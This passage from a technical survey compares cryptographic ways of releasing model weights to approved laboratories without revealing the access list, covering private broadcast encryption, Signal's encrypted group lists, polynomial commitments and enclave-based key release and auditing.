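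Kiayias and Samari, in *Lower Bounds for Private Broadcast Encryption*, studied how small a file can be if it hides its recipients. Their strongest results apply to what they call atomic schemes, in which the ciphertext consists of separate parts and each recipient uses its keys to open one or more of them. The slots described above are an example. They concluded that such a scheme needs at least one part per recipient, or one per possible recipient if it also hides the number of recipients.

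The argument is that if 100 members had only 99 parts, two members would have to open the same part. Suppose members 7 and 12 use the same key to do so. When the list-keeper removes member 7, it must stop using that key, or member 7 could still open the file. Member 12 then notices that one of its keys has stopped working and learns something about who has left.

However, Kobayashi, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Tight lower bounds and optimal constructions of anonymous broadcast encryption and authentication*, found that the proof relied on an unstated assumption that any two recipients who opened the same part used identical keys. It was unclear whether existing anonymous schemes met this condition. They proved the same limits from properties that most existing schemes have. They also identified schemes close to the limits. These schemes need space for about one basic value per recipient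 plus six more. At 32 bytes per value, 100 members need about 3.4 kilobytes instead of 8.

Kiayias and Samari proved a much weaker limit for schemes of any other design. Hiding both the recipients and their number takes at least roughly one bit per possible recipient, plus the space for one encrypted key. For 10,000 organisations, that is a little over a kilobyte. Kobayashi and colleagues knew of no scheme that achieved this size.

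Files can be smaller if the privacy is weaker. Kiayias and Samari describe a proposal by Nelly Fazio and Irippuge Milinda Perera that hides the recipients from outsiders but lets recipients learn about one another. This might be enough if no recipient helps the host. But a developer distributing a terabyte would not notice a saving of a few kilobytes, and would do better to keep the stronger privacy.

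### Encrypting to a rule

The list-keeper could encrypt the weights for anyone who meets certain conditions, instead of naming each recipient. In hidden-credential systems, a server encrypts a resource so that only someone with the right credential can read it. The user does not have to show the credential, and the server does not have to announce which one it requires. According to *Oblivious Transfer with Hidden Access Control Policies*, by Camenisch, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, these systems do not fully hide the policy, because a user whose credentials satisfy it learns something about it. One later protocol hid everything, but for arbitrary policies its communication grew exponentially with the policy's length.

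Attribute-based encryption supports more complicated rules. The list-keeper might issue one laboratory a key with the attributes "university" and "biosecurity", then encrypt the file key for anyone who has both. A laboratory approved later and given the same attributes could open the existing file without a new slot. In the basic version, the host can read the rule in the file and use it to narrow down who the recipients are. *Hiding the Policy in Cryptographic Access Control* (Müller and Katzenbeisser, 2011) extended such a scheme so that an observer cannot identify which of many possible rules the sender used.

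In predicate encryption, a more general form, each ciphertext contains hidden data and each key contains a test that the data must pass. *Predicate privacy in encryption systems* (Shen, Shi and Waters, 2009) considered whether the test could be secret too. The test cannot stay secret if anyone can encrypt, because a thief with a stolen key can encrypt different data and see which ciphertexts the key opens.

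These methods suit a programme open to everyone in a category. They are less suitable for a list of 100 chosen organisations, because the rule would have to name all 100 and would be as long as the slots it replaced. They also depend on an authority whose master key can create a key for any file, so anyone who stole that master key could read every model released under the system.

### Hiding which model a member opens

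Camenisch and colleagues combined anonymous credentials with oblivious transfer, which lets a user obtain one record from a database without revealing which one. In their 2011 system, each record has its own access policy. The database operator encrypts the records and policies and gives every user a full encrypted copy. To open a record, a user needs help from the operator, who does not learn who is asking, which record or policy is involved, or whether the attempt succeeds.

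Suppose the possible requirements are "university", "biosecurity" and "UK". A policy that requires the first two is (1, 1, 0). A British university approved for biosecurity has the credential (1, 1, 1). Multiplying the matching positions and adding the results gives 2, and subtracting the number of requirements, which is also 2, leaves 0. A British university without biosecurity approval has the credential (1, 0, 1), which gives 1 and a difference of −1.

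The user calculates this difference from the encrypted policy without being able to read it, and proves in zero knowledge that the calculation used a genuine credential. The database then multiplies the hidden difference by a random number and combines the result with a disguised form of the record's key. If the difference is 0, the key is unchanged and the user can recover it. Otherwise, the user gets a random value.

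The system can also reject members whose approval the issuer has withdrawn. The issuer sorts the removed members' numbers and signs each neighbouring pair. If 13 and 40 are one such pair, member 20 proves that its hidden number lies between them.

But this does not hide the access list from whoever runs the database, since they set the policies. A developer would have to run it and leave the host to store the encrypted weights. Members would also have to download every model to hide which one they wanted, which would take about 22 hours for ten models of one terabyte each. Camenisch and colleagues explain that, with one database server, privacy this strong always requires either communication or computation that grows with the size of the database.

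Later designs addressed other limits. *Oblivious Transfer with Hidden Access Control from Attribute-Based Encryption* (Camenisch, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2012) presents a system that protects the user's identity even if the database and the key issuer work together. *Adaptive Oblivious Transfer with Hidden Access Policy Realizing Disjunction* (Guleria and Dutta, 2014) addresses policies that accept either of two qualifications, which some earlier systems could handle only by storing the record twice.

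For one very large file, private broadcast encryption is the most practical of these methods. It adds a few kilobytes, doesn't need a service to stay online and works with any list of names. Oblivious transfer might be worth the overhead if a developer offered many small models and members needed to hide which ones they used.

### What the host and the auditor can still record

The host can log downloads, but it cannot tell which ones led to a successful decryption. A log of 1,000 downloads might come from 100 members and 900 strangers. The strangers help to hide the members, but the host has to send a petabyte of data to serve all 1,000 downloads. If only members download the file, they need to use a relay that hides their addresses or get a copy from somewhere else.

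An auditor can find out who was able to open the file if the list-keeper cooperates. The list-keeper saves the random numbers it used for each slot, and the auditor repeats the encryption with the members' public keys. If the results match, the auditor knows that those 100 members received the file key. The auditor can use the same method to check that the dummy slots contain only zeros. But the auditor cannot establish which members decrypted the weights, or trace a leaked copy to its source, because every member's copy is identical.

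To remove a member, the list-keeper has to encrypt the next version of the model under a new file key and leave out that member's slot. Deleting the slot from the current version is not enough, because the member may already have the file key. Re-encrypting the current version and replacing it at the host helps only if the member has not saved the old file.

A thief can exploit saved copies in the same way, by downloading the encrypted weights today, stealing a member's private key five years later and decrypting the weights without contacting anyone. If the host checked credentials instead, a stolen one would stop working once the list-keeper revoked it. Members can reduce the risk by creating a separate key pair for each model and destroying the private key after recovering the file key. They must then protect the file key for as long as they keep it, since it opens every saved copy of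 that version.

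## 2013 to 2026: a host that checks requests against an encrypted list

A host that checks anonymous credentials can refuse anyone without one, but it has no list from which to delete a member. The host could instead store an encrypted access list and check every request against it. To remove a member, the list-keeper tells the host which entry to delete.

The messaging service Signal stores the membership of its chat groups in encrypted lists and checks requests against them. Using this design to control access to model weights would be a new application.

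### When the issuer also does the checking

A BBS credential needs pairings because the host checks it with only a public key. If the same party issues and checks the credentials, it can use a secret key for both tasks and needs only simpler arithmetic. Melissa Chase, Sarah Meiklejohn and Greg Zaverucha introduced this kind of credential, called a keyed-verification credential, in a paper first circulated in 2013.

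The credential is a message authentication code (MAC), a value that only someone with the secret key can compute or check. For example, suppose the server works modulo 23 and its secret numbers are 3 and 4. To certify member 7, the server picks a random number, 3, and raises it to the power 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which gives 18 modulo 23. The credential is the pair (3, 18).

The member can disguise the pair by raising both numbers to the same random power. For example, squaring them gives (9, 2), which is another valid credential for member 7 because 9^31 leaves a remainder of 2. The server cannot link the new pair to the one it issued.

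The member must also hide the 7. It sends 9 unchanged, but replaces the 7 with 9^7 × 6^3 = 13 and the second half of the credential with 2 × 12^4 = 3. The numbers 6 and 12 are public, and the member chose the exponents 3 and 4 at random. The server uses its secret numbers to compute 9^3 × 13^4 ÷ 3 and gets 4. If the credential is valid, the 7 cancels out and the result depends only on the random factors the member added. The server has published 6^4 = 8, and with the member's exponents, 8^3 ÷ 12^4 also equals 4. The member proves in zero knowledge that it knows exponents that give this result, and the same proof covers the hidden 7.

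The rate-limited credentials mentioned earlier also work this way. IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026) describes a single server that issues credentials and later checks them with the same private keys, but cannot link the two events. A server that can check these credentials can also create them. This matters less in Signal's design because a credential certifies only who a user is, and the encrypted list determines what that user may do.

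### Why Signal moved its lists to a server

Signal's earlier chat groups, introduced in 2014, had no membership list on the server. Members' phones exchanged messages about who was in the group. jimio (2019) explains in *Technology Preview*, a post on Signal's blog, that two changes made at the same time could arrive in different orders on different phones, leaving members with different lists. If Alice removes Bob while Charlie withdraws Alice's right to remove anyone, phones that receive Alice's message first drop Bob, while phones that receive Charlie's first keep him.

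A readable list on the server would have solved this, but anyone who broke into the server or subpoenaed its operator could have read every group's membership. *The Signal Private Group System and Anonymous Credentials Supporting Efficient Verifiable Encryption* (Chase, Perrin and Zaverucha, 2019) described a list that the server stores and enforces without being able to read it. All members of a group share a master key, which the server does not have. For each member, the server holds an encrypted identifier and a role, such as administrator.

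### Why an identifier always produces the same entry

Signal's system leaves out the random number that makes ordinary encryptions of the same name differ. The app derives three secret numbers, *a*, *a*₀ and *a*₁, from the group's master key. It also turns the member's identifier into three values: *M*₁, which encodes the identifier reversibly, and *M*₂ and *m*₃, which are two different hashes of it. The entry is the pair

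*E*₁ = *M*₂^(*a*₀ + *a*₁*m*₃) and *E*₂ = *E*₁^*a* × *M*₁.

Suppose member 7's identifier gives *M*₁ = 13, *M*₂ = 3 and *m*₃ = 4, and the secret numbers are *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 3 and *a*₁ = 1. Modulo 23, *E*₁ = 3^7 = 2 and *E*₂ = 2^2 × 13 = 6, so the entry is (2, 6). Another member reads it by dividing 6 by 2^2 modulo 23, which gives 13. The member then hashes the identifier again and checks that the result leads back to *E*₁ = 2.

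Each identifier produces only one entry, which a member can work out without seeing the list. This is necessary because a member has to prove that an entry is its own before the server lets it download the list. Having one entry per identifier also lets the server reject duplicates. Otherwise, a malicious member could add itself repeatedly and stay on the list after one of its entries was deleted.

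The host cannot find names by hashing guesses, as it could with a list of hashed names, because turning a guess into an entry requires the three secret numbers. A list-keeper with several models should use a different key for each, because otherwise a laboratory approved for two models could have the same entry on both lists, and the host could count the overlap.

### How a member proves that an entry is its own

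The server gives each user a credential, valid on a stated day, for the user's identifier. The user identifies itself to collect the credential, but the server does not learn which groups the user belongs to. The credential comes with a proof that the server used its published settings, so the server cannot mark users by issuing their credentials under different keys.

When member 7 wants to use the group, it connects again without identifying itself. It computes its entry, (2, 6), and sends it with the date and a disguised credential. It must then prove that the identifier in the credential is the one in the entry.

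The disguised credential is *M*₁ multiplied by a blinding value. If the blinding value is 8^2, the result is 8^2 × 13 = 4. The second half of the entry is also a multiple of *M*₁, 2^2 × 13 = 6. Dividing the first product by the second cancels the 13, so 4 ÷ 6 should equal 8^2 ÷ 2^2, and both leave 16. The member proves that it knows the two exponents without revealing them. If the credential had belonged to member 5, the identifiers would not have cancelled. Another part of the proof shows that the member computed *E*₁ from the same identifier with the group's real key.

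The server checks the proof and looks for (2, 6) on its list. If it finds the entry, it allows whatever that entry's role permits. Every member has the master key and can compute everyone else's entry, so without the credential, member 12 could send (2, 6) and pose as member 7.

### Security proofs and costs

Chase and colleagues prove that the server learns nothing about identifiers from their encryption if a standard problem, decisional Diffie–Hellman, is hard. The problem is to tell *g*^(*ab*) from a random number, given *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*. They also prove that nobody can feasibly find two different entries that decrypt to the same identifier, even with the key, so a member can't add a duplicate by encrypting an identifier in a different form.

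Chase and colleagues' proof that users cannot forge credentials depends on a simpler MAC from the 2014 work. The only known security proofs for that MAC assume that attackers combine the numbers only through the permitted operations and do not exploit how a computer represents them. Cryptographers often accept this assumption, but a proof that relies on it is weaker support than one based on a standard hard problem. Chase and colleagues also model their hash functions as perfectly random, and they only sketch the proof that using a credential reveals nothing more than the statement proved.

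The 2019 draft contains no timings, but its formulas are enough to estimate data sizes and checking time. On an elliptic curve with 32-byte values, an entry takes 64 bytes, so a list of 100 entries takes 6.4 kilobytes. To prove its entry, a member sends ten curve values and a proof of about twelve numbers, roughly 700 bytes in total. The server needs about 34 exponentiations to check this message, which would take under four milliseconds at a tenth of a millisecond each.

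Even with the proofs, the server can see which entries make requests and when somebody adds or deletes an entry. It also enforces the roles in its own software, so no cryptography stops it from treating an ordinary member as an administrator.

### Giving each laboratory its own key

Members of a Signal group are supposed to see who else is in it, but each approved laboratory should see only its own entry. The shared master key makes that impossible. In the example, a thief who copied the host's list and broke into the least careful of the 100 members could read all the names. Removing that member from the list would not help, because it would still have the key. Chase and colleagues accept this risk for Signal because replacing a group's key quickly and reliably is complicated.

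The list-keeper can avoid the problem by treating each laboratory as a separate group with one member. It generates 100 master keys, gives one to each laboratory, and sends the host 100 entries, each with the public value needed to check proofs for it. The host stores 96 bytes per laboratory, or 9.6 kilobytes in total. A thief who breaks into member 12 then exposes only member 12, unless the thief also breaks into the list-keeper. Dummy entries can hide the size of the list.

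Somebody still has to issue the identity credentials. If the host issues them and only the 100 approved laboratories ask for them, the host learns the list on the first day. Signal avoids this because all its users collect credentials, whatever groups they belong to. A hosting company with 10,000 customers could do the same by having its software collect a credential for every customer every day, which would hide the approved laboratories among the 10,000 when credentials are issued. The laboratories could also collect credentials from a separate identity service. With keyed verification, that service would have to share its secret key with the host, so a BBS credential might suit this arrangement better.

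A host with the secret key could forge an identity credential for anyone, but it would still need a laboratory's master key to make a proof for that laboratory's entry. Separate keys also prevent a removed member from working with a dishonest server to impersonate someone still in the group, which is possible in Signal's original design because the removed member has the master key.

### What the host learns from a recurring entry

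The encrypted list hides names but not patterns of use. Member 7 sends the same entry with every request, so the host can link those requests to each other. The host can also link requests when a member reuses a random number.

This matters little for a single download of the plain file, because each entry appears only once. For repeated use, the list-keeper can issue new keys each month and send the host a new list in a different order. The host can then link only four or five requests at a time, provided members do not reveal themselves by always connecting at the same hour.

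A stronger remedy is to have the member prove that one of the 100 entries is its own without revealing which. This is like a ring signature, except that the host holds encrypted entries instead of public keys it might recognise. The host can still exclude a removed member by taking that member's entry out of the set.

Hiding the entry makes auditing harder. If entries were visible, the host's log would show that the member with entry (2, 6) downloaded the model on a certain day. If that copy leaked, the list-keeper could decrypt the entry without a separate opening key or the member's help. The host could also limit each entry to one download without knowing whose it was. A developer that releases plain weights once per member should probably leave the entries visible, while one that issues weekly keys has more reason to hide them.

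Deleting a visible entry is simple and takes effect as soon as the host receives the instruction. The other 99 members do not have to update anything, unlike with an accumulator. But the host sees which entry was deleted and can look through that member's past requests.

### The complaint about Signal's server

crnkovic.dev's *Signal Groups V2 is a privacy downgrade* objects that the new system gives Signal's server information it did not have before. The server now holds the authoritative record of each group. It can see how many groups exist and when members created them. A phone that fetches or changes the record has to connect from some network address, so a server that kept logs could list the addresses that use each group. It could also pick out the administrators, because only they can make certain changes. The cryptography hides a user's identifier, but that achieves little if the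 connection has already given the user away.

Under the old system, the server could only infer group membership from the timing of messages. If someone twice sent messages to the same ten people within a second, those people were probably in a group. The server had no comparable way to identify the administrators.

jimio's post had already given Signal's reason for the change. Without a single authoritative list, phones could not agree on who belonged to a group, and no one could reliably enforce different roles. crnkovic.dev accepts this in a note from May 2023, which says that the new system was not a mistake and that the article's subject was what it cost in privacy.

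That answers the case for a central list but not the complaint about IP addresses, which is more serious for weights. A phone fetches a group's record quickly, but a terabyte download exposes the member's IP address for hours unless a relay hides it. Signal's old design would not work here, because a host that refuses strangers needs some record of whom to accept.

The article also makes the slightly overstated argument that members can no longer deny belonging to a group, since the server has mathematical proof that someone at their address is a member. The proof shows that a member made a request, but only the server's log connects that request to an address. The server could have written any address there, though a court might still believe the log.

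### A list written as a polynomial

Zhang and Wang propose a different way to store a list that the host cannot read. A trusted issuer encodes the whole list, and the verifier checks members against blinded commitments instead of names. Their framework uses polynomial commitments on elliptic curves and lets the issuer change the list. The paper is a January 2026 preprint, so other cryptographers still need to scrutinise its security claims.

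The underlying idea is to write the list as a polynomial that equals zero only for members. Suppose three members have the numbers 3, 5 and 9. In arithmetic modulo 17, the polynomial is

*P*(*x*) = (*x* − 3)(*x* − 5)(*x* − 9) = *x*^3 + 2*x* + 1.

Substituting 5 gives 125 + 10 + 1 = 136, which is 8 × 17, so the remainder on division by 17 is 0. Substituting 4, which belongs to nobody, gives 73, and the remainder is 5.

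The host must not see the coefficients, because it could use them to solve the polynomial and recover the members. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, showed how to commit to a polynomial with one short value. Someone who knows the polynomial can then prove its value at a chosen point. The commitment is typically 48 bytes, whether the list has three members or a million.

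The method evaluates the polynomial at a secret point *s*. If *s* = 2, then *P*(2) = 13, and the host receives *g*^13. When the numbers are large, the host cannot work out the exponent from this value. Because *P*(5) = 0, the polynomial divides exactly by (*x* − 5), leaving (*x* − 3)(*x* − 9), which equals 7 at *s* = 2. Member 5 receives *g*^7 as its witness. A pairing lets the host use *g*^7, *g*^13 and a public *g*^2 to check that 7 × (2 − 5) equals 13 modulo 17, without learning the exponents. The two sides match because 7 × (2 − 5) = −21, and −21 + 34 = 13.

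If someone's number is not on the list, the division leaves a remainder, so there is no polynomial from which to compute a witness. Anyone who knew *s* could still forge a witness, so systems with many independent users take precautions so that nobody knows it. For an access list, the list-keeper can choose *s* and keep it, because it is already entitled to approve anyone.

In this form, the member shows the host its number. To stay unlinkable, the member would have to disguise its witness and prove in zero knowledge that it knows a matching number. The commitment is then a kind of accumulator, and members need new witnesses whenever the list changes. For 100 members, the new witnesses total 4.8 kilobytes. A developer that already combines BBS credentials with an accumulator would gain little from switching to this scheme.

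### Can a thief guess the names?

Zhang and Wang claim security against an attacker who has taken everything the verifier stores. Whether this kind of encoding can protect a list of laboratories depends on what a requester has to supply.

It would be dangerous for the issuer to give the host each coefficient of *P* hidden in an exponent, instead of one commitment, because the host could then test any number for membership without seeing the coefficients or asking for a witness. For *x*^3 + 2*x* + 1, the host would hold *g*^1, *g*^0, *g*^2 and *g*^1, where the powers of *g* repeat every 17 steps. To check the number 5, it would raise these to the powers 125, 25, 5 and 1 and multiply the results. This gives *g*^136, which is 1 because 136 is a multiple of 17, so 5 is a member.

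A thief who copied the four values could do the same. If each laboratory's number were a hash of its name, the thief could test every plausible name. With 100 members, one test takes about 100 exponentiations, or ten milliseconds. Testing a million names would take under three hours on one processor.

A better encoding cannot prevent this if the host decides using only a name and its own stored data, because a thief with the same data can repeat the host's calculation for each candidate name. Either the requester must contribute something the thief does not have, such as a witness or a secret key, or the numbers must be too random to guess, or another party must take part in every check. Before using Zhang and Wang's framework, a developer should establish which of these safeguards it relies on, and whether its security claim still holds when the attacker has a short list of likely names.

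Chase and colleagues faced the same issue with a smaller part of Signal's system, in which users commit to the keys that protect their profile pictures and names. The commitment is always the same for a given key, so it does not hide a key that someone can guess. They consider it sufficient because profile keys are random, but a laboratory's name is not random and can be guessed.

With the single commitment *g*^13, the host cannot test a name on its own, because it has no witness. But an update can expose the new member. If the list-keeper adds member 4, the value in the exponent changes from 13 to 13 × (2 − 4), which leaves 8. A host that has kept the old commitment can try each possible number *x*, using a pairing to check whether 13 × (2 − *x*) gives 8, and only 4 does. Checking a million names at a millisecond each would take about 17 minutes.

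The list-keeper can prevent this by multiplying the polynomial by a new random number at every update. The zeros stay the same, so members can still prove they belong, but the host no longer knows how the new value should relate to the old one. Giving members random 128-bit numbers instead of hashed names would also work, and would protect the list even if the coefficients leaked.

### Replacing Signal's design before quantum computers arrive

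Signal's encrypted lists are secure only if exponents are hard to recover, and a large quantum computer could recover them. Someone could therefore copy a list now and read it years later. An old access list might still be useful, because a laboratory that received a model in 2026 may still have it.

In *A Quantum-Safe Private Group System for Signal from Key Re-Randomizable Signatures*, Connell, Faller and colleagues (2026) explain why engineers cannot simply replace each component of Signal's current system with a quantum-safe one. The current system combines credentials, encryption and proofs that all use the same arithmetic with exponents. The quantum-safe counterparts of these components usually need much larger proofs. According to IBM, whose researchers worked with Signal's, a direct replacement would probably have increased bandwidth by up to a hundred times.

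The new design gives each member a separate pseudonym key in every group. The server can identify a request as coming from "member #3 of this group", but cannot link that key to the user's identity or to the same user's key in another group. Other members can tell whose key it is. The design also moves some of the checking from the server to the members.

It relies on signatures whose keys can be re-randomised, meaning that one public key can be turned into another that looks unrelated. For example, in arithmetic modulo 23 with *g* = 2, if a laboratory's private key is 3, its public key is 2^3 = 8. Someone else picks the random number 4 and computes 8 × 2^4, which gives a new public key of 13. The matching private key is 3 + 4 = 7, since 2^7 also gives 13. The laboratory can sign with 7 once it learns the random number, but anyone who sees only 8 and 13 cannot tell that they are related.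 A quantum computer could break the scheme in this example. The researchers obtained the same property by modifying ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme that cryptographers expect to resist quantum attacks.

The same technique would suit an access list. The list-keeper could re-randomise 100 laboratories' ordinary public keys, give the host the results, and privately send each laboratory the random number used for its key. The host could then check signatures against 100 keys that it could not match to any public directory. The laboratories would not have to create new keys, which a ring signature would require. The host could still link requests made with the same key, as it can with Signal's current entries.

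Connell and colleagues report that the main operations in their tests were more efficient than those of Signal's current system. As a rough guide to sizes, the smallest version of unmodified ML-DSA has a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature, so a list of 100 keys would need about 131 kilobytes. That is around 20 times the size of Signal's encrypted entries, but it would add only about a thousandth of a second to the terabyte download. Bandwidth matters far more to a messaging service that handles group changes for millions of people.

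Signal can replace the components in stages. *A Call to Action* (2026), a Real World Crypto talk on the project, recommends starting with those that protect stored membership data, because attackers can already collect that data. Authentication can wait longer, because a login forged in 2040 cannot get anyone into a server in 2026. A list-keeper could follow the same order, replacing the encryption of names first and the members' proofs later.

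As of March 2026, Signal had not committed to the new design. IBM said Signal planned to explore what implementing it would involve.

### Old lists and missing entries

A host that cannot read or forge entries can still restore an old list or leave entries out. Chase and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server could do both in Signal's system. If the list controls access to model weights, restoring an old version could readmit a removed member, and leaving out an entry could lock out an approved one.

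This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the list-keeper removes member 13 on Tuesday. On Wednesday the host's disk fails, and its staff restore Monday's backup. Member 13's entry is back on the list, and the host can't tell it apart from the other encrypted entries.

The list-keeper should therefore sign each version of the list, along with the model's name, a version number and an expiry time. Without the model's name, the host could use the list for a less dangerous model to grant access to a more dangerous one. Without an expiry time, the host could keep using an old list, because its signature would remain valid. If each list expires after, say, 24 hours, the list-keeper has to sign a new statement every day, even when nobody has joined or left. Each statement is about 100 bytes, but if the list-keeper's signing system fails for a day, every member loses access until someone repairs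 it.

Expiry times protect against mistakes by an honest host, and against an intruder who can replace the list but not the software that checks it. A dishonest host can ignore expiry times, and if it has the readable weights, it can give them to anyone without consulting a list. If the host stores only encrypted weights and shares the decryption key with a separate log service, that service can get the current version number directly from the list-keeper and refuse any request checked against an older list.

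The list-keeper can let each member check for its own entry without seeing the others. To do this, it arranges the entries in a hash tree, signs the value at the top and sends each member the few hashes that connect its entry to that value. If the host then refuses a valid request, the member can send the hashes and the signed value to the auditor, who can check that the entry was on the list that day. The refusal is harder to prove, because a dishonest host can say that the request never arrived. The member can repeat the request through a relay that the auditor runs, so the auditor sees the host's answer.

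## 2016 to 2026: looking up the list in protected hardware or across several servers

A laboratory using Signal's design needs a secret key and a credential before the host can match the laboratory to an encrypted entry. Other systems look up an ordinary name in a list but hide the lookup. In a private membership test, one party has a list, another has a name, and the test reveals only whether the name is on the list. To use such a test for weights, the list-keeper could put the list in an enclave on the host's computer, or split it among servers that cannot read their parts on their own. Researchers built these tests to check for malware, stolen passwords and hostile internet addresses, so controlling access to weights would be a new use.

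### From comparing two lists to looking up one name

Membership tests grew out of private set intersection, in which two parties find the entries their lists share and learn nothing else. If one list contains a single name, the result is a membership test.

Suppose the list-keeper hashes three names to the numbers 3, 4 and 6 and raises each to a secret power, 5. In arithmetic modulo 23, this gives 13, 12 and 2. The list-keeper sends these three numbers to the requester, whose name hashes to 3. The requester picks a secret power, 2, and sends back 3^2 = 9. The list-keeper returns 9^5 = 8. The requester undoes its secret power by computing 8^6 = 13 and finds 13 among the three numbers. The list-keeper saw only 9, which could have come from any name.

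Here the requester learns the answer, which doesn't help a host, because an unapproved requester can claim that the answer was yes. *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts* (Wang and Reiter, 2019) describes a system that gives the answer to the party that has to act on it. A website that receives a suspicious login asks other websites whether they have seen the same password in suspicious logins. The websites that hold the lists learn neither the password nor the answer, even if they don't follow the protocol.

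A host could query the list-keeper in the same way, but it would need each requester's name to do so and could record every name the list-keeper confirmed. The list-keeper would also have to stay online, in which case it could release the decryption keys itself. Running the test between the requester and the host is no better, because the host would need the list.

The usual objection to set intersection was the size of the list. Tamrakar, Ekberg and colleagues (2016), who were planning for 67 million entries, write in *The Circle Game* that both the data sent and the server's work grow in proportion to the list. With 100 entries, the list-keeper sends only about three kilobytes, so size is not a problem here. The remaining reason to look beyond set intersection is that somebody other than the host must hold the list.

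### Probing the list one name at a time

A requester who can submit any name can recover the whole list by asking about every plausible organisation. At 1,000 queries a second, checking a million names takes 17 minutes. Limiting queries gives only modest protection, since someone with 2,000 laboratories they suspect are on the list can check them all within a year at six queries a day.

Some tests also leak enough for the person asking to keep testing guesses without the server. Wang and Reiter measure this by *extraction complexity*, roughly the number of queries the holder of a list can answer before somebody can test guesses against it on their own computer. A list of hashed names does worst on this measure. Wang and Reiter report that their protocol does substantially better on it than earlier ones with similarly small messages.

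A requester for model weights only needs to ask about itself. The program that checks the list can therefore require a certificate from an identity service and a signature on a fresh challenge, and reject a query about any other name. An organisation can then learn only whether it is itself approved. The host must not run the identity service, because a host that could issue certificates could test all million names under false identities. Tamrakar and colleagues assume that the operator of a lookup server may pose as a user in this way and submit any queries it likes.

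The host could still compile the list by watching who downloads a terabyte of weights after the test. Everybody should therefore be able to download the encrypted weights, and the test should always return a reply of the same length, containing either the decryption key or meaningless bytes.

### Hiding the lookup from the machine's owner

An enclave hides its contents from the computer's operator, but the operator may still see which parts of memory it uses. If the program reads member 7's entry directly, the location it reads can identify member 7 even though the entry is encrypted.

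Tamrakar and colleagues designed their system for phones that query a server to check whether an app is malware. The malware dictionary is too big for the enclave (one of the two types they used allowed a program one megabyte of memory), so the server stores it outside and passes it through the enclave in a continuous loop. The enclave compares every waiting query with every entry, so the operator sees the same movement of data whatever the queries are.

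Tamrakar and colleagues wanted answers within a couple of seconds. The main alternative to their carousel was Path ORAM, which fetches the wanted entry along with decoys and reshuffles them after each lookup. Path ORAM answers a single query faster, but it repeats the work for each one, whereas one turn of the carousel answers every waiting query. On the same hardware, the carousel could keep up with 2.75 times as many queries on Intel's enclaves and nearly ten times as many on ARM's.

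A list of 100 names needs neither method. At 32 bytes per hashed name, it takes up 3,200 bytes, which fits in the enclave. An operator who manipulates the computer's memory tables can usually see which 4-kilobyte page the program uses, but the whole list fits on one page. An attack on the processor's cache can distinguish 64-byte blocks, which would narrow a query down to two names. The program can prevent this by comparing each queried name with all 100 entries, even after it finds a match.

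Tamrakar and colleagues also accepted a false alarm for about one harmless app in 1,024, since the user could check again with the vendor. The same error rate in an access list would wrongly approve about ten of every 10,000 outsiders. The list-keeper should store full hashes instead of the compressed formats that cause such errors.

*Gyokuro* (Nakatsuka, Dutly and colleagues, 2026) avoids the lookup. When an item arrives, the enclave signs a receipt with the current value of a counter, which it advances after sending a batch of items to storage. Someone who has the receipt later asks for the current value. If it is higher than the value on the receipt, the enclave must have processed the item. The reported time for this check is about 7 milliseconds, with each processor core handling around 1,400 checks a second, however large the database is. Independent monitors download the database and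 check that nothing has since disappeared from it.

The person asking never mentions the item, so even an operator who could see everything inside the enclave would not learn which item it was. But the design assumes that the database is public, and the monitors treat a missing item as evidence of cheating. An access list has to be secret, and the list-keeper has to be able to remove members, so the simple comparison with 100 entries suits the purpose better, although it is slower in theory.

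### Releasing the key to an approved member

The enclave can also act on the result of the lookup. NVIDIA describes an existing practice of sending a model's decryption key to a protected virtual machine after checking that nobody has altered the machine. This check usually happens once, at startup, and does not slow later requests. To keep the access list hidden, the list-keeper would send it along with the key.

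The list-keeper first reviews a small program and records its hash. The host starts the program in an enclave, which creates a key pair. The list-keeper sends a random number, and the enclave returns an attestation, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The attestation contains the program's hash, the random number and a fingerprint of the enclave's public key. Without the fingerprint, the host could pass on a genuine attestation and substitute its own public key. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to prove that a public key belongs to the approved program.

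If everything matches, the list-keeper encrypts the list and the weight key so that only this enclave can read them. Member 7 also checks the attestation, then sends its encrypted certificate and signature. The program compares the member's name with all 100 entries, adds a log entry that only the auditor can decrypt, and returns the weight key. The member doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because the program can read the name and encrypt it correctly for the log.

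To remove a member, the list-keeper sends a new list. To guard against old copies, the program should fetch the current version number from the list-keeper whenever it starts and at regular intervals.

Relying on an attestation means trusting the company that signs it. Breckenridge and colleagues ran their prototype on Google's cloud, which gave them a statement signed by Google instead of the chip's own. A list-keeper who wants to hide a list from Google should not rely on Google's assurance that it can't read the list. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) identifies another gap in the same service. The operating system's source code is open and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders cannot reproduce an individual build, because building it requires private signing keys.

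### Running the model in an enclave

If members may keep readable weights, the enclave does little work and its speed hardly matters. Otherwise, the program should send the weight key only to another enclave that runs the model, and that enclave has to handle the entire terabyte.

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, tested whether auditors could inspect a large model under such conditions. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. It used software from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies the model's internal values as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the protection added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time.

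That figure compares inspection inside an enclave with the same inspection outside one. The graphics processors calculate at nearly full speed in both cases, and the delay comes from encrypting the data they exchange with the main processor. Normally, the software records the steps for producing a word fragment and replays them with a single instruction. The inspection tools do not work during a replay, so the main processor has to issue hundreds of instructions one by one.

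| How the model runs | Enclave off | Enclave on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps, no inspection | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate steps, no inspection | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate steps, with inspection | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1, McCann-Sayles and Verma give increases of 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and 33.4 per cent with inspection, so the times in the table appear to come from another model. The percentages also leave out the largest slowdown, which comes from giving up the recorded steps and makes the model about three and a half times slower even with the enclave off. An inspection inside the enclave takes nearly five times as long as ordinary use outside it.

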